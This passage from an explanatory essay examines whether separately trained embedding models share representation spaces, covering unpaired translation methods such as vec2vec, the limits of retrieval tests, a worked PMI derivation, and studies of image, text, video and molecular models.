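Top-1 accuracy isn't inflated by crowding in this way, but a perfect score requires less information than it seems to. Picking one item out of 8,192 (2¹³) takes 13 bits, about as much as picking one word from a vocabulary of 8,000, while vec2vec's training passages were 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

Thirteen perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions, such as whether the passage is about a person or whether it is about something before 1900, would be enough to identify the right passage. Less carefully chosen questions would leave some ties, but a few more questions would usually break them. With 20 independent questions, each true of half the passages, the chance that any other passage shares all of the right one's answers is under 1%. The test also gets harder only slowly as candidates are added. Each doubling requires one more perfectly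 chosen question, so a test with a million candidates would need 20.

This gives a lower bound on how much information the translator preserves. The translated vector may carry hundreds more bits about the passage, but retrieval could be perfect without them.

Retrieval can also succeed when a translated vector is well off target. Suppose a translated vector of length one has a cosine of 0.80 with its target. Its component at right angles to the target then has length 0.6, so 0.6², or 36%, of its squared length is off target. But the wrong candidates are usually much further away. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04, and the highest among 8,191 random candidates would be only about 0.14. Even if the translation's cosine with its target were 0.2, putting 96% of its squared length off target, the target would rank above all 8,191 more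 than 99.9% of the time.

Real embeddings are less spread out than random directions. If the differences between texts were spread over only 100 directions, the best wrong candidate would score about 0.36, and with 50 directions it would score about 0.5. The estimate of 0.53 for GTR to GTE, with the shared part removed, is well above the first score but only slightly above the second. So it isn't surprising that translations with large errors retrieve the right text nearly every time, as long as the candidates are a random sample of Wikipedia.

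### Harder candidates

A tougher test would include near-duplicates, such as two hospital notes that differ only in whether the patient received penicillin. In the earlier example, the translation has a cosine of 0.80 with its target. A wrong candidate at right angles to the target can have a cosine of at most 0.6 with that translation, so it can never rank above the target. But a wrong candidate that has a cosine of 0.98 with the target can reach 0.90, and it ranks above the target if the translator's error points even slightly towards it.

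How often this happens depends on the kind of error. If errors point in random directions in 768 dimensions, a single near-duplicate at 0.98 would win about once in 10,000 tries, and one at 0.999 about once in five. Systematic errors are more serious. If one model barely encodes negation, for example, its translated vectors can't reliably separate a note about a patient who received a drug from a note about one who didn't, and the same mistake will recur in every such pair. A test built from pairs like these would show whether two models encode the same particular distinctions, which matters far more for a shared ontology than whether both identify a passage as being about penicillin.

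The medical records are a partial version of this test, since hospital notes resemble one another more than random Wikipedia passages do. But they were also unlike anything in the translators' training data, and the scores don't show how much each factor contributed to the errors. With GTE and E5, which share a base network, the untranslated vectors identified the right record 98% of the time, compared with 54% to 60% for vec2vec's translations. Vec2vec therefore lost many of the differences between records that both models had kept.

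A low retrieval score can also be fairly harmless. The TESSERA model summarises a year of satellite readings for each 10-metre square of land as a vector of 128 numbers. In *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, Yang and Feng (2026) used matched examples to train a converter from version 1.1 vectors to version 2 vectors. The converted vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.962 with the real version 2 vectors, but the right square ranked first among 1,278 only 28% of the time. Squares in the same field probably look almost identical, so many of the wrong answers may have been nearly right. Yang and Feng also trained a classifier on real version 2 vectors to identify the type of land cover. It was correct for 93.7% of real vectors, 91.7% of converted ones and 6.1% of unconverted ones.

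They also found that a higher cosine does not always mean higher accuracy. At a set of new sites, a converter with a mean cosine of 0.902 gave 59.7% accuracy, while one with 0.875 gave 78.4%. There were four test sites, and two-thirds of the points were in a single class, so the size of the gap may not hold elsewhere.

The density of candidates also matters in the dispute over whether image and text models converge. Koepke and colleagues found that a picture's nearest neighbour in an image model had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 with it when there were 1,024 pictures to choose from, and 0.91 when there were a million. Two models can agree on a neighbour when there are few candidates simply because there is no better match, but when there are many, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make of car for the text model.

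Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the fall in agreement on large collections is at least partly an effect of scale. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of 15 million than in one of 1,024, so the two tests compare the models at different levels of detail. If the number of neighbours grows with the collection, agreement stays roughly stable, as Koepke and colleagues also found. Shi and colleagues are right that the fall is not evidence against coarse agreement. But someone asking about shared concepts wants to know whether models agree at the fine level, and tests on small collections can't measure that.

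### Later tests of unpaired translation

For text models, mini-vec2vec reproduced the near-perfect retrieval scores. Between images and text, vec2vec has done badly.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tried to match image models with text models without any paired examples, using MS COCO, a collection of captioned pictures. They report the fraction of candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the true match does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and unlike mean rank, this fraction doesn't grow with the number of candidates. vec2vec was generally close to chance. mini-vec2vec averaged 0.223, and their own method, which builds on mini-vec2vec's clustering step, averaged 0.154. In a list of 8,192 candidates, a score of 0.154 would put about 1,260 wrong ones ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million matched pairs,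 scored 0.0006, which would put about five wrong ones ahead.

Even an alignment this rough preserves some meaning. Schnaus and colleagues used theirs to label small photographs with the closest class name in the text model's space. With ten classes, 47.4% of the labels were correct, compared with 10% expected from guessing. A translator can evidently get the broad category right while failing badly at finding the individual item.

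The following month, *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) reported 105 runs on COCO, five for each of 21 pairs of models. By the paper's criterion, vec2vec failed in all 105 runs, mini-vec2vec in 102, and the method from Schnaus and colleagues in 68. Mini-vec2vec's average score of about 0.23 was still much better than chance. A new method that aligns a collection of models together never failed, and its average scores were between 0.006 and 0.015.

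The hypothesis behind vec2vec covers only models of the same medium, so these results don't refute it. But they show that it is risky to treat a failed translation as proof that two spaces have nothing in common. Better methods raised the scores on the same data from chance to about 1% in about a year.

### The same problems with words

Much of this had already happened in research on word translation. Conneau and colleagues' method for matching languages without a dictionary did very well on its original tests. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) then tested it under different conditions. The method's top choice was a correct translation 81.9% of the time from English to Spanish, but less than 0.1% of the time from English to Estonian, Finnish and Greek. About one run in ten did much better on those three languages. A far larger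 Finnish corpus didn't help.

The method was just as fragile when Søgaard and colleagues kept the languages fixed. English and Spanish vectors matched well if both came from the same kind of text (Wikipedia, parliamentary debates or medical documents), but the score was close to zero if they came from different kinds. It also fell from 81.9% to zero when the researchers trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm.

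When Søgaard and colleagues started the search with a dictionary of words spelled identically in both languages, the scores for Estonian, Finnish and Greek rose to between 28% and 43%. So the spaces still had something in common, and part of the failure was in the search, as with vec2vec. But those scores are still far below the one for Spanish, and the original choice of languages and texts had made the shared geometry look more general than it was.

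The test words also made the scores less reliable. Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) found in *Lost in Evaluation* that about a quarter of the entries in the standard test dictionaries were proper nouns, such as names of people and places. A name has little meaning to translate, and its vector depends on what the training texts happen to say about the person or place. The dictionaries also lacked some valid translations, which lowered scores because those translations were counted as errors. For English to Bulgarian, one system seemed to beat another by 6.7 percentage points, but the lead shrank to 0.1 points when the researchers checked the answers by hand.

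Kementchedjhieva and colleagues tested how much the training text matters when German and English word vectors are matched. When both sets of vectors came from Wikipedia, 83.0% of names were matched correctly, a higher share than for any other kind of word. With vectors from collections that had much less parallel content, accuracy fell from 69.0% to 64.0% on common nouns, but to 37.6% on names. Much of the success with names had depended on the German and English Wikipedias covering the same people and places in similar ways. Passages from Wikipedia also contain many names, and a retrieval score can't be used to tell how many of its 13 bits come from them.

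## How shared training data can produce translation

German and English names matched well when both sets of word vectors were trained on Wikipedia. The shared-statistics explanation extends this idea to everything a model learns. It holds that matching patterns in the training data are enough to produce matching representation spaces. This can be proved mathematically for one kind of learner, and a small case can be worked out by hand.

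### Pointwise mutual information

The relevant pattern is how often two things occur together compared with chance. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of two words a and b is

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the share of all neighbouring word pairs that consist of a followed by b, and P(a) and P(b) are each word's share of all words. If the words occurred independently, P(a, b) would equal P(a) times P(b), and the PMI would be log 1, which is 0. The PMI is positive if b follows a more often than it would by chance, and negative if it does so less often.

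Suppose a tiny collection of text contains 108 pairs of neighbouring words, all drawn from a vocabulary of four. These are invented counts:

| | mountain | trail | dragon | monster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain | 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| trail | 8 | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| dragon | 2 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| monster | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Every row and column adds up to 27, so each word makes up a quarter of the text. If words were paired by chance, each pair would occur in a sixteenth of cases, or 6.75 times. "Mountain" and "trail" occur together 8 times, which gives a PMI of log₂(8/6.75), or 0.245. Counts of 16, 2 and 1 give PMIs of 1.245, −1.755 and −2.755.

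### From counts to a rotation

A contrastive learner is trained to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from pairs made by drawing two words at random according to their frequency. The training data contains equal numbers of both kinds, and the learner estimates which kind each pair is. Its score for a pair is the dot product of the two words' vectors, adjusted by a constant that is the same for every pair.

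The pair "mountain, trail" turns up 8 times in the real pile and, on average, 6.75 times in the random one. So when the learner sees this pair, the odds that it is real are 8 to 6.75. The training penalty is smallest when the score equals the logarithm of the true odds, and log(8/6.75) is the PMI. (A bigger random pile would divide all the odds by the same number, which only changes the constant.) A perfectly trained learner therefore satisfies

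v(a) · v(b) = PMI(a, b) + C

where v(a) is the vector for a. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, note that this identity holds for both of the usual contrastive objectives, as long as the model is free to put each item's vector anywhere.

If the learner has only two numbers for each word, C has to be 0.755 for these counts. The dot products are then 2, 1, −1 and −2, and these vectors produce them:

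| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| mountain | (1.22, 0.71) |
| trail | (1.22, −0.71) |
| dragon | (−1.22, 0.71) |
| monster | (−1.22, −0.71) |

For "mountain" and "trail", for example, 1.22 × 1.22 is about 1.5 and 0.71 × −0.71 is about −0.5, which add up to 1. The four words form the corners of a rectangle, with the hiking words on the right and the fantasy words on the left.

A second learner now trains on Portuguese text in which *montanha*, *trilha*, *dragão* and *monstro* have the same counts. Its dot products must also be 2, 1, −1 and −2. Dot products determine lengths and angles, so the Portuguese words form the same rectangle, perhaps turned or flipped. After a quarter turn, *montanha* would be at (−0.71, 1.22) and *trilha* at (0.71, 1.22).

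The same holds for any number of words and dimensions. The length of any weighted sum of vectors depends only on the weights and the dot products between the vectors. If models A and B have the same dot products, replacing each of A's vectors with its counterpart in B leaves the length of every such sum unchanged. A linear map that preserves all lengths is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Given enough matched examples, the Procrustes formula would find that map and translate every word perfectly.

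If recording loses no information, as Huh and colleagues assume, the result extends to images and text. Photographs and captions are then two sets of labels for the same events, so the counts are the same for both.

### Dragons and horoscopes

This derivation doesn't require the text to be true or to refer to anything real. In the invented table, swapping "mountain" with "dragon" and "trail" with "monster" leaves every count unchanged. Without matched examples, an algorithm could therefore translate "mountain" as *dragão* and still fit the counts perfectly. An algorithm given matched examples would translate "dragon" as accurately as "mountain", even though dragons don't exist.

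Ramidi and Scharp, who give this example, point out that the same is true of pictures of dragons. Other expressions, such as "Sherlock Holmes", "round square", "and" and "if", have stable patterns of use without naming a thing in the world. Some apparent descriptions of the world depend on how people measure it. A rise from 5 to 10 degrees looks like getting "twice as hot" in Celsius, but not in Fahrenheit, where the same rise is from 41 to 50.

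For an ideal contrastive learner, perfect translation requires only that the two PMI tables match. Both models' training texts could be entirely false, as long as they were false in the same way. For example, two models trained on horoscopes would probably learn very similar associations with "Scorpio", even if those associations were not true of actual Scorpios.

### Where the patterns come from

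But in most text, unlike in horoscopes, the things described help cause the patterns. In the passage about hikers that Ramidi and Scharp quote, Søgaard explains that words used together "tend to refer to things that, in our experience, occur together". Ramidi and Scharp extend the point to images. If one person photographs a dog while another describes it, an image model that learns from the photograph and a text model that learns from the description both learn indirectly from the same dog.

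If this is right, a PMI table is a rough record of which things occur together in the world, and two models that share the table share some of the world's structure. Ramidi and Scharp think this structure could even reveal what words refer to. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. According to Bender and Koller, it never understands them, because it has no experience of things like coconuts. Ramidi and Scharp suppose that the octopus also has a camera. It could embed its own pictures, search for a map between them and the islanders' words, and use that map to work out what a coconut looks like without having seen one. This is unpaired translation between images and text, so whether it would work is partly an empirical question.

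A table of co-occurrences still leaves out a lot. The sentence "there was no trail on the mountain" adds as much to the count for "mountain" and "trail" as a sentence about a trail that exists. The table also can't show which of two things causes the other, or whether both are effects of something else. Large language models may recover more because they learn from much richer patterns than pairs of words, but those are also patterns in what people wrote.

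Søgaard's phrase "in our experience" matters because human experience and the devices people use to record the world both filter it before any model learns from it. Ramidi and Scharp note that ordinary photographs capture only light with wavelengths between about 380 and 780 nanometres, the range human eyes detect. People usually take them from human eye level, and compression discards details that people tend not to notice. Sound recordings use sampling rates suited to human hearing, and they come in stereo because listeners have two ears. A species that flew or lived in the deep sea would record the same planet differently, and Ramidi and Scharp doubt that we can assume an alien's embeddings would align with ours.

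When a text model and an image model have similar representation spaces, the cause could be the structure of the world. It could also be that humans produced both kinds of data and paid attention to the same things each time. This human selection doesn't remove the world's influence, since a photograph of a mountain still depends on the mountain.

### Objections to the PMI account

Bangachev and colleagues doubt that convergence on a common PMI table explains the agreement between real models. One reason is that the tables may not match. "Dragon" appears with different words in fantasy novels than in a handbook on Komodo dragons, and PMI may also differ between images and text.

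Even a shared table might not fit into the models' vectors. These models use at most 4,096 numbers per item, but the table covers billions of items. It can fit only if a few thousand patterns account for nearly all its entries, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that they do. The four-word table fits into two dimensions because its invented counts are unusually regular.

Some PMI tables can't be reproduced by the dot products of any set of vectors, however many dimensions the vectors have. Suppose "salt" has a higher PMI with "pepper" than either word has with itself, which is plausible, since people rarely write "salt salt". The squared distance between the two vectors is v(salt)·v(salt) + v(pepper)·v(pepper) − 2 v(salt)·v(pepper). If each dot product equaled the corresponding PMI, this would be negative, which is impossible for real vectors.

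A learner can avoid this problem by using separate encoders for the two halves of a pair, as CLIP does for pictures and captions. But the spaces of two such learners are then no longer guaranteed to be related by a rotation. Stretching one encoder's space in some direction and shrinking the other's to compensate leaves every dot product between them unchanged, so two learners could have the same table but different distances within their spaces.

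CLIP and similar models also learn a "temperature", a number that scales all the scores, and when a model learns its temperature, the best solution no longer satisfies the identity. Researchers have derived the identity only for certain contrastive learners, so its relevance to large language models and many image models is unclear.

These are good objections to the exact derivation, but they are weaker against the broader idea that similar data produce similar spaces. A language model trained to predict the next word also learns which words tend to occur together. And even a proof limited to idealised learners shows that matching statistics *can* be enough for translation, so successful translation alone doesn't establish shared concepts.

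### Attributes instead of co-occurrence

In place of the PMI table, Bangachev and colleagues propose that models share a table of objects and their attributes. They write a model's vector for an item X as

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every model. A dog might have ones for "animal", "four-legged" and "pet". M(X) lists how strongly a particular model weights each of the item's attributes, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A gives each attribute its own direction in that model's space.

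If those directions are nearly at right angles, the dot product of two items depends mainly on the attributes they share. Two items with many attributes in common will therefore be close together in any good model, but how close depends on weights that vary between models. This would explain why Gröger and colleagues found that image and text models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

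To test the proposal, Bangachev and colleagues took 24 models, including language models, text and image embedding models, and models like CLIP that handle both text and images. For each model they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a combination of a few features, here between 32 and 128 from a list of 16,384. On captioned pictures from COCO, models usually shared more nearest neighbours when the researchers compared these sparse descriptions instead of the original vectors. The improvement was clearest between models that handle different media. The researchers also paired up the features of two models as closely as they could, and the match was thousands of standard deviations better than when they shuffled the items.

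They then sorted common English words by frequency and measured how closely language models and text embedding models agreed on each group of 500. Agreement was highest for the most frequent words and fell for rarer ones, roughly in line with one over the square root of frequency, as sampling error usually does. The trend persisted when they used only words that every model treats as a single token, and when they used only one part of speech.

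The proposal doesn't explain where the attributes in its table come from, although a table of objects and attributes sounds much more like a shared ontology than a table of co-occurrences does. Breathing fire, for example, is an attribute of dragons that models can only have learned from stories and pictures. Models may pick up attributes from patterns of use, in which case the proposal describes the form in which they store shared statistics. The frequency result fits this reading well, because more examples give better estimates of a pattern, but it also fits the idea that models learn concepts and need examples to do so. It is also unclear whether the features in a sparse autoencoder correspond to concepts at all.

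### Models with less data in common

If shared statistics explain translation between models, translation should get worse as the models' training data diverge. Researchers can test this most cleanly in artificial worlds, such as a game of Othello, but they can also use some large models that have much less training data in common than two language models trained on the web.

Some of the tests that follow measure only similarity, by giving two models the same inputs and checking whether they relate those inputs to one another in the same way. Others train a translator and try it on new items, which is more demanding because a single rule has to work across the whole space.

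Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) measured only similarity in *Unique Lives, Shared World*, but they separated their models' training data unusually well. They trained 20 models, each on video from one person's camera. Eight learned from video of people working in their own kitchens, with an average of about four hours per model. Another eight learned from walks of one to three hours through cities such as Bangkok and Venice. The other four each learned from 30 to 38 hours of one person's week.

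During training, a model receives one video frame in full and another with up to 95% of it hidden, and must fill in the missing parts. When the frames show the same place from different positions, matching corresponding patches between them helps with this task. Han and colleagues therefore compared how the two models matched patches. For each patch in a test image, they found the five patches in a second image that each model attended to most, then calculated the fraction that the two models shared. Since each image has 256 patches, chance would give a score of about 0.02 out of 1. The average scores were between 0.45 and 0.49 for frames close together in time, and between 0.26 and 0.29 for frames further apart.

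The architecture and training objective were not enough to produce this agreement. Han and colleagues also trained models with the same architecture and objective on four other kinds of video: a screen recording of a software tutorial, a fixed camera in an empty room, a street surveillance camera and a recording of the video game Minecraft. All four models had almost nothing in common with a standard model trained on varied scenes, whereas the single-life models came to agree with it after 30 minutes to two hours of video.

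The footage of the room and the street showed the real world, but that was not enough either. Two frames from a fixed camera are nearly identical, so a model learns little from them about how a scene changes with viewpoint. The Minecraft result is harder to explain, because players do move through three-dimensional scenes. Perhaps the game's blocky images are too unlike the test photographs.

This is some of the better evidence that the world itself can make models agree. The videos recorded different people's lives, but whether two patches show the same corner of a table is a fact about the scene, so two models that both get the answer right will agree. However, this agreement concerns visual geometry and is little evidence of whether the models have concepts such as "kitchen". The videos also have a lot in common, since all of them came from people moving around at human height. The content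 of the videos also mattered, since models trained on kitchens resembled one another more than they resembled models trained on city walks.

### Models of molecules and materials

The human filter should matter less for models trained on physics and chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins, along with a few ordinary language models. Some models take a molecule as input in the form of a string of characters, and others take the positions of its atoms in space. This study also measured only similarity.

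Models that read strings and models that take atomic positions had more similar neighbourhoods than Huh and colleagues had found between images and text. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute this partly to the test molecules, which were small and close to their resting shapes. For such molecules, the string contains most of the relevant information about the structure, so the two inputs carry nearly the same information. This is close to the lossless recording that Huh and colleagues assumed.

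All these models deal with the same physics, but their training data strongly affected how similar they were. Among the models that predict energies from atomic positions, those that shared a training set were consistently more alike on familiar kinds of materials than those that shared an architecture. For example, an eSEN model trained on the OMat24 dataset was closer to an EqV2 model trained on OMat24 than to another eSEN model trained on different data. The MACE-OFF models, trained on small molecules, predicted the energies of small molecules well but differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including some with a very similar architecture. Models can therefore predict physical properties well without learning the same representation space.

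On larger molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the pattern reversed, and the models grouped by architecture. Nearly all of them performed poorly on these molecules, but by measures of overall structure they were more alike than on familiar materials. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models' vectors had collapsed to nearly the same limited information. The high similarity was therefore a sign that the models were missing the same information.

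The researchers' main finding is that models become more similar to the best one as their predictions improve, which they take as a sign of convergence on physical reality. This trend is hard to interpret for materials because the best model, UMA, had trained on OMat24 among other datasets, and the researchers measured both accuracy and similarity on OMat24. Another model trained on OMat24 would probably score well on both, whatever it had learned about physics. Shared data are a less likely explanation for the similar trend they found for small molecules, because the best model there had trained only on materials.

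Most of the models that take atomic positions as input learned from calculated energies rather than measured ones. The calculations used density functional theory, an approximate method for simulating electrons, so the models can share its errors.

### One rotation for 44 models

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* goes further than a similarity score, because it fits a rotation between two models and tests it on new items. The study covers 25 image models and 19 language models. For each pair of models, the researchers fitted the rotation to 10,000 matched items and tested it on 10,000 others. Instead of checking whether each vector landed in the right place, they asked whether the step from one item to another pointed the same way in both models:

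cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the first model's vector for item i after the rotation, and bᵢ is the second model's. They did this for single items (pictures and their captions) and for concepts, where a model's vector for "dog" is an average over many examples.

| Models compared | Steps between single items | Steps between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Two image models | 0.45 | 0.73 |
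| Image model and language model | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Untrained networks scored close to zero, so architecture alone doesn't produce this agreement.

The paper contrasts these results with lower scores for the positions of single items, which were 0.36, 0.31 and 0.19. The contrast probably means less than it seems to, because the researchers added each model's average vector back before comparing positions, and that average cancels out when one item is subtracted from another. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between the models' averages, which also made cosine scores hard to compare for vec2vec.

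The language models had the most training data in common. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo were all trained on overlapping collections such as Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages), Wikipedia, books and GitHub. These models also agreed most with each other, as the shared-statistics explanation predicts, but their agreement could also arise because they all work with text.

The comparisons between images and language offer better evidence that models don't need the same training files. DINO, an image model trained without captions, matched Llama 3 about as well as CLIP did, scoring 0.306 to CLIP's 0.311. The captions in CLIP's training data therefore can't account for the agreement. But humans produced both the text and the photographs, and both came largely from the web. The paper's appendix lists reasons to think that shared data aren't the whole explanation, but it doesn't settle how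 to separate the effect of shared data from that of the world's structure.

### Translating without matched examples

The octopus has a harder task because it has no matched examples from which to fit a rotation. Schnaus and colleagues tried much the same task with image and text models. In their main test, the pictures and captions didn't correspond to each other, but both came from COCO and so had the same mix of scenes. To see how much the shared mix helped, they kept the COCO pictures and took the captions from another collection, Stanford Paragraph Captions. The average share of wrong candidates ranked ahead of the right one rose from 0.154 to 0.236, where chance is 0.5. Most of the increase came from one way of extracting vectors from the language models.

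So the algorithm doesn't depend on samples from a single collection, though it recovers only broad meaning. The octopus could perhaps work out that a coconut is a kind of food, but it would probably have trouble picking one out of a pile of fruit.

A few matched pairs help the method a great deal. With 20 pairs for one image model and one language model, it did at least as well as five of seven rival methods did with 1,000. The method evidently gets from the unpaired geometry much of what those methods have to learn from matched pairs.

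The two caption collections still have a lot in common, since both consist of sentences people wrote to describe pictures. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that much of the text on the web doesn't describe anything visible and may share less structure with images.

They also compared similarity scores with unpaired translation results in seven fields, including astronomy, medicine and chemistry. Translation tended to be better between more similar spaces, and similarity accounted for 69% of the variation in the results. High similarity is therefore a reasonable sign that a translator could be learned, which makes the studies that measured only similarity more informative. But exceptions are still possible, and neither Han and colleagues nor Edamadaka and colleagues trained a translator. The usual similarity scores also require matched items, so they can't yet be used to predict success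 when no matches are available.

In one of the biological tests, the two "languages" were sets of measurements of blood cells. One set recorded which genes were active, and the other recorded which stretches of DNA were accessible. On average, 8.9% of the wrong candidates ranked ahead of the right one. The data contain no human descriptions, so the shared structure presumably comes from the biology of the cells. The shared statistics fairly clearly reflect the world here, even though neither set of measurements contains anything resembling a concept.

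The brain scans mentioned earlier are another case in which the data differ but translation works. Schnaus and colleagues tested both the original method, by Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, and their own on 56 pairings of people. They averaged over all runs because someone without matched examples couldn't tell which run was best. The original method ranked about 3.5% of wrong candidates ahead of the right one and the new method ranked 3.3% ahead, which is no real difference given how much the results varied. Both results are far better than those for images and text.

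These people had all lived different lives, so their experience overlapped much less than the training data of two language models. But their brains had almost the same architecture, and Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the brain may organise any input in much the same way. They point out that blind people use the visual cortex to read Braille.

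## How architecture, training objective and measurement can produce translation

Some artificial networks are more closely related than two people's brains because they started out as the same network. GTE, E5 and Stella, the BERT family in the vec2vec tests, are a likely example. When Jha and colleagues left these models' vectors untranslated, the right Wikipedia passage still ranked first at least 99% of the time, compared with about 0% for models with different base networks.

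### Inherited coordinates

Developers usually build an embedding model by continuing to train a pretrained language model. According to *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024), for example, the base multilingual version of E5 started from the public model xlm-roberta-base. A Chinese version of Stella started from another company's embedding model, according to its model card, *stella base zh*.

Jha and colleagues don't specify whether GTE, E5 and Stella started from the same pretrained BERT weights, but their results are hard to explain if they didn't. Even if BERT's architecture favoured certain directions, nothing would put those directions in the same order in two copies trained from different random starting weights.

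Inherited weights would keep the order the same. Suppose the parent model's vector for a text has length 1, and two descendants each add a change of length r. If the changes are at right angles to the parent's vector and to each other, the cosine between the descendants' vectors is 1/(1 + r²). The lowest untranslated cosine among the three models, 0.38 for Stella and E5, would mean r is about 1.3. So further training could change a vector by more than its original length and still leave enough of the parent's vector to identify the text.

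The inherited part helps less with unusual texts. When Stella's vectors were compared unchanged with E5's, the right tweet ranked first 89% of the time and the right medical record 59% of the time. Still, six of the 20 translations between text models in vec2vec's main test were between two models in the BERT family, and the success of those six is very weak evidence that separately trained models converge.

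### What different base networks still have in common

GTE has a different base network from GTR, which is built on T5, and Granite, which is built on RoBERTa, so inherited weights can't explain translation between GTE and either model. But all three are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, and the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis covers only models with the same training objective. Ramidi and Scharp also raise the possibility that shared structure comes from the embedding algorithms.

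This can explain retrieval only if the architecture or objective makes the models place the *same text* in corresponding positions, rather than just giving the two clouds similar outlines.

Untrained networks can produce vectors that translate well. Suppose one model counts how often 50 chosen words occur in each passage, then multiplies the 50 counts by a table of random numbers to get a 768-number vector. A second model does the same with a different random table. Random tables of this size roughly preserve angles and distances, so passages with similar counts get similar vectors within each model. A linear translator could convert one model's vectors into the other's exactly, and a rotation would come close. Retrieval would then be nearly perfect for passages with distinctive counts.

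Real networks are much deeper than this, and the untrained ones in the study of 44 image and language models scored close to zero. But Jha and colleagues report no test with untrained networks, so some of vec2vec's success could come from similarities between the texts that any transformer would preserve.

### Contrastive training

The training objective also affects the shape of the cloud of vectors, since contrastive training pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (2022) describes training E5 this way, with the other texts in each batch treated as unrelated. Because the vectors usually have a fixed length, this tends to spread them over the surface of a sphere.

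This makes two clouds more alike but unpaired translation harder, because it smooths away the irregularities that methods like vec2vec need. So this effect of contrastive training alone can't explain why unpaired translation succeeds between different base networks. Some irregularities must survive in both models and correspond to the same texts.

Contrastive losses can also differ from one another. Shi and colleagues compared two of them, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in an idealised setting where both models learn the same relations between items. If D is the squared distance between two items in the InfoNCE model, the squared distance in the spectral model is

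g(D) = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, so every item keeps its nearest neighbours, but no rotation can match the two sets of distances. Lowering only InfoNCE's temperature has a milder effect, since it multiplies all the squared distances by the same number.

Real networks differed by more than this. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with the two losses on 500,000 pictures, and all 64 pairs of networks failed a preset test of whether they gave each picture the same neighbours. After a simple rescaling and shift, correcting for any distortion that keeps distances in order removed only about 15% of the remaining disagreement. Even switching from one contrastive loss to another can therefore change which items a network places together.

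Agreement also seems to depend on how much of their training two models share. Shi and colleagues measured shared nearest neighbours in collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned pictures. For language models that differed only in their random seeds, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by less than 1%. The typical reduction was about 14% for pairs of image models and a third for an image model and a language model. These comparisons changed several things at once, so they can't show how much of the loss was due to the training objective.

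### Why weight decay can make models agree

Training can also determine properties of a model that the data do not. For example, a linear autoencoder compresses its input with one table of weights (the encoder) and rebuilds it with another (the decoder). If we double one number in the compressed vector and halve the decoder weights that use it, the output stays the same but the distances between compressed vectors change. No amount of data can determine which version is right.

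Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, can determine which of these solutions training reaches. If one encoder weight and one decoder weight must have a product of 1, the values 2 and 0.5 give a penalty of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, while 1 and 1 give a penalty of 2. Two runs with weight decay will therefore both reach the balanced solution. Starting from very small weights has nearly the same effect without a penalty, because gradient descent with small steps preserves the initial balance between encoder and decoder. This is an example of implicit regularisation, in which the training procedure itself favours some solutions over others.

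Shi and colleagues tested this with pairs of autoencoders. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, distances and neighbours matched in none of 48 pairs at any finite sample size, and in none of 500 pairs with unlimited data. With weight decay or small starting weights, they matched reliably at 4,096 examples. The unconstrained runs still encoded the same information, so a linear translator that can stretch could convert between them, but a rotation could not.

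Weight decay had a weaker effect on neighbours in image networks. With 250,000 training pictures, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. However, the networks' distances differed more than their outputs did when trained without weight decay, and adding it removed that excess.

### How similarity scores rise by chance

Part of the apparent agreement between models comes from how researchers measure it. One popular score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), subtracts each model's average vector from its vectors for a set of test items, then takes the dot products between all the items within each model. It measures how well the two resulting tables match, with 1 meaning they are identical apart from scale.

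With many dimensions and few items, nearly all the vectors in a model are close to right angles to one another. Each table then has large values on its diagonal, where an item is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so two tables look alike even if the models are unrelated. For n items with d purely random numbers each, the expected CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.5 for vectors of 1,024 numbers and 0.89 for vectors of 8,192. The inflation is smaller for real models, because their vectors vary mainly in fewer directions, but it can still make wider models look more similar.

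Overlap between two models' nearest neighbours is much less vulnerable to inflation from model width. If each item has ten neighbours out of 1,023 possible ones, the overlap expected by chance is just under 0.01, however wide the models are.

Searching through layers also inflates the reported score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer network this way gives 768 chances to find a high score, and deeper networks give more.

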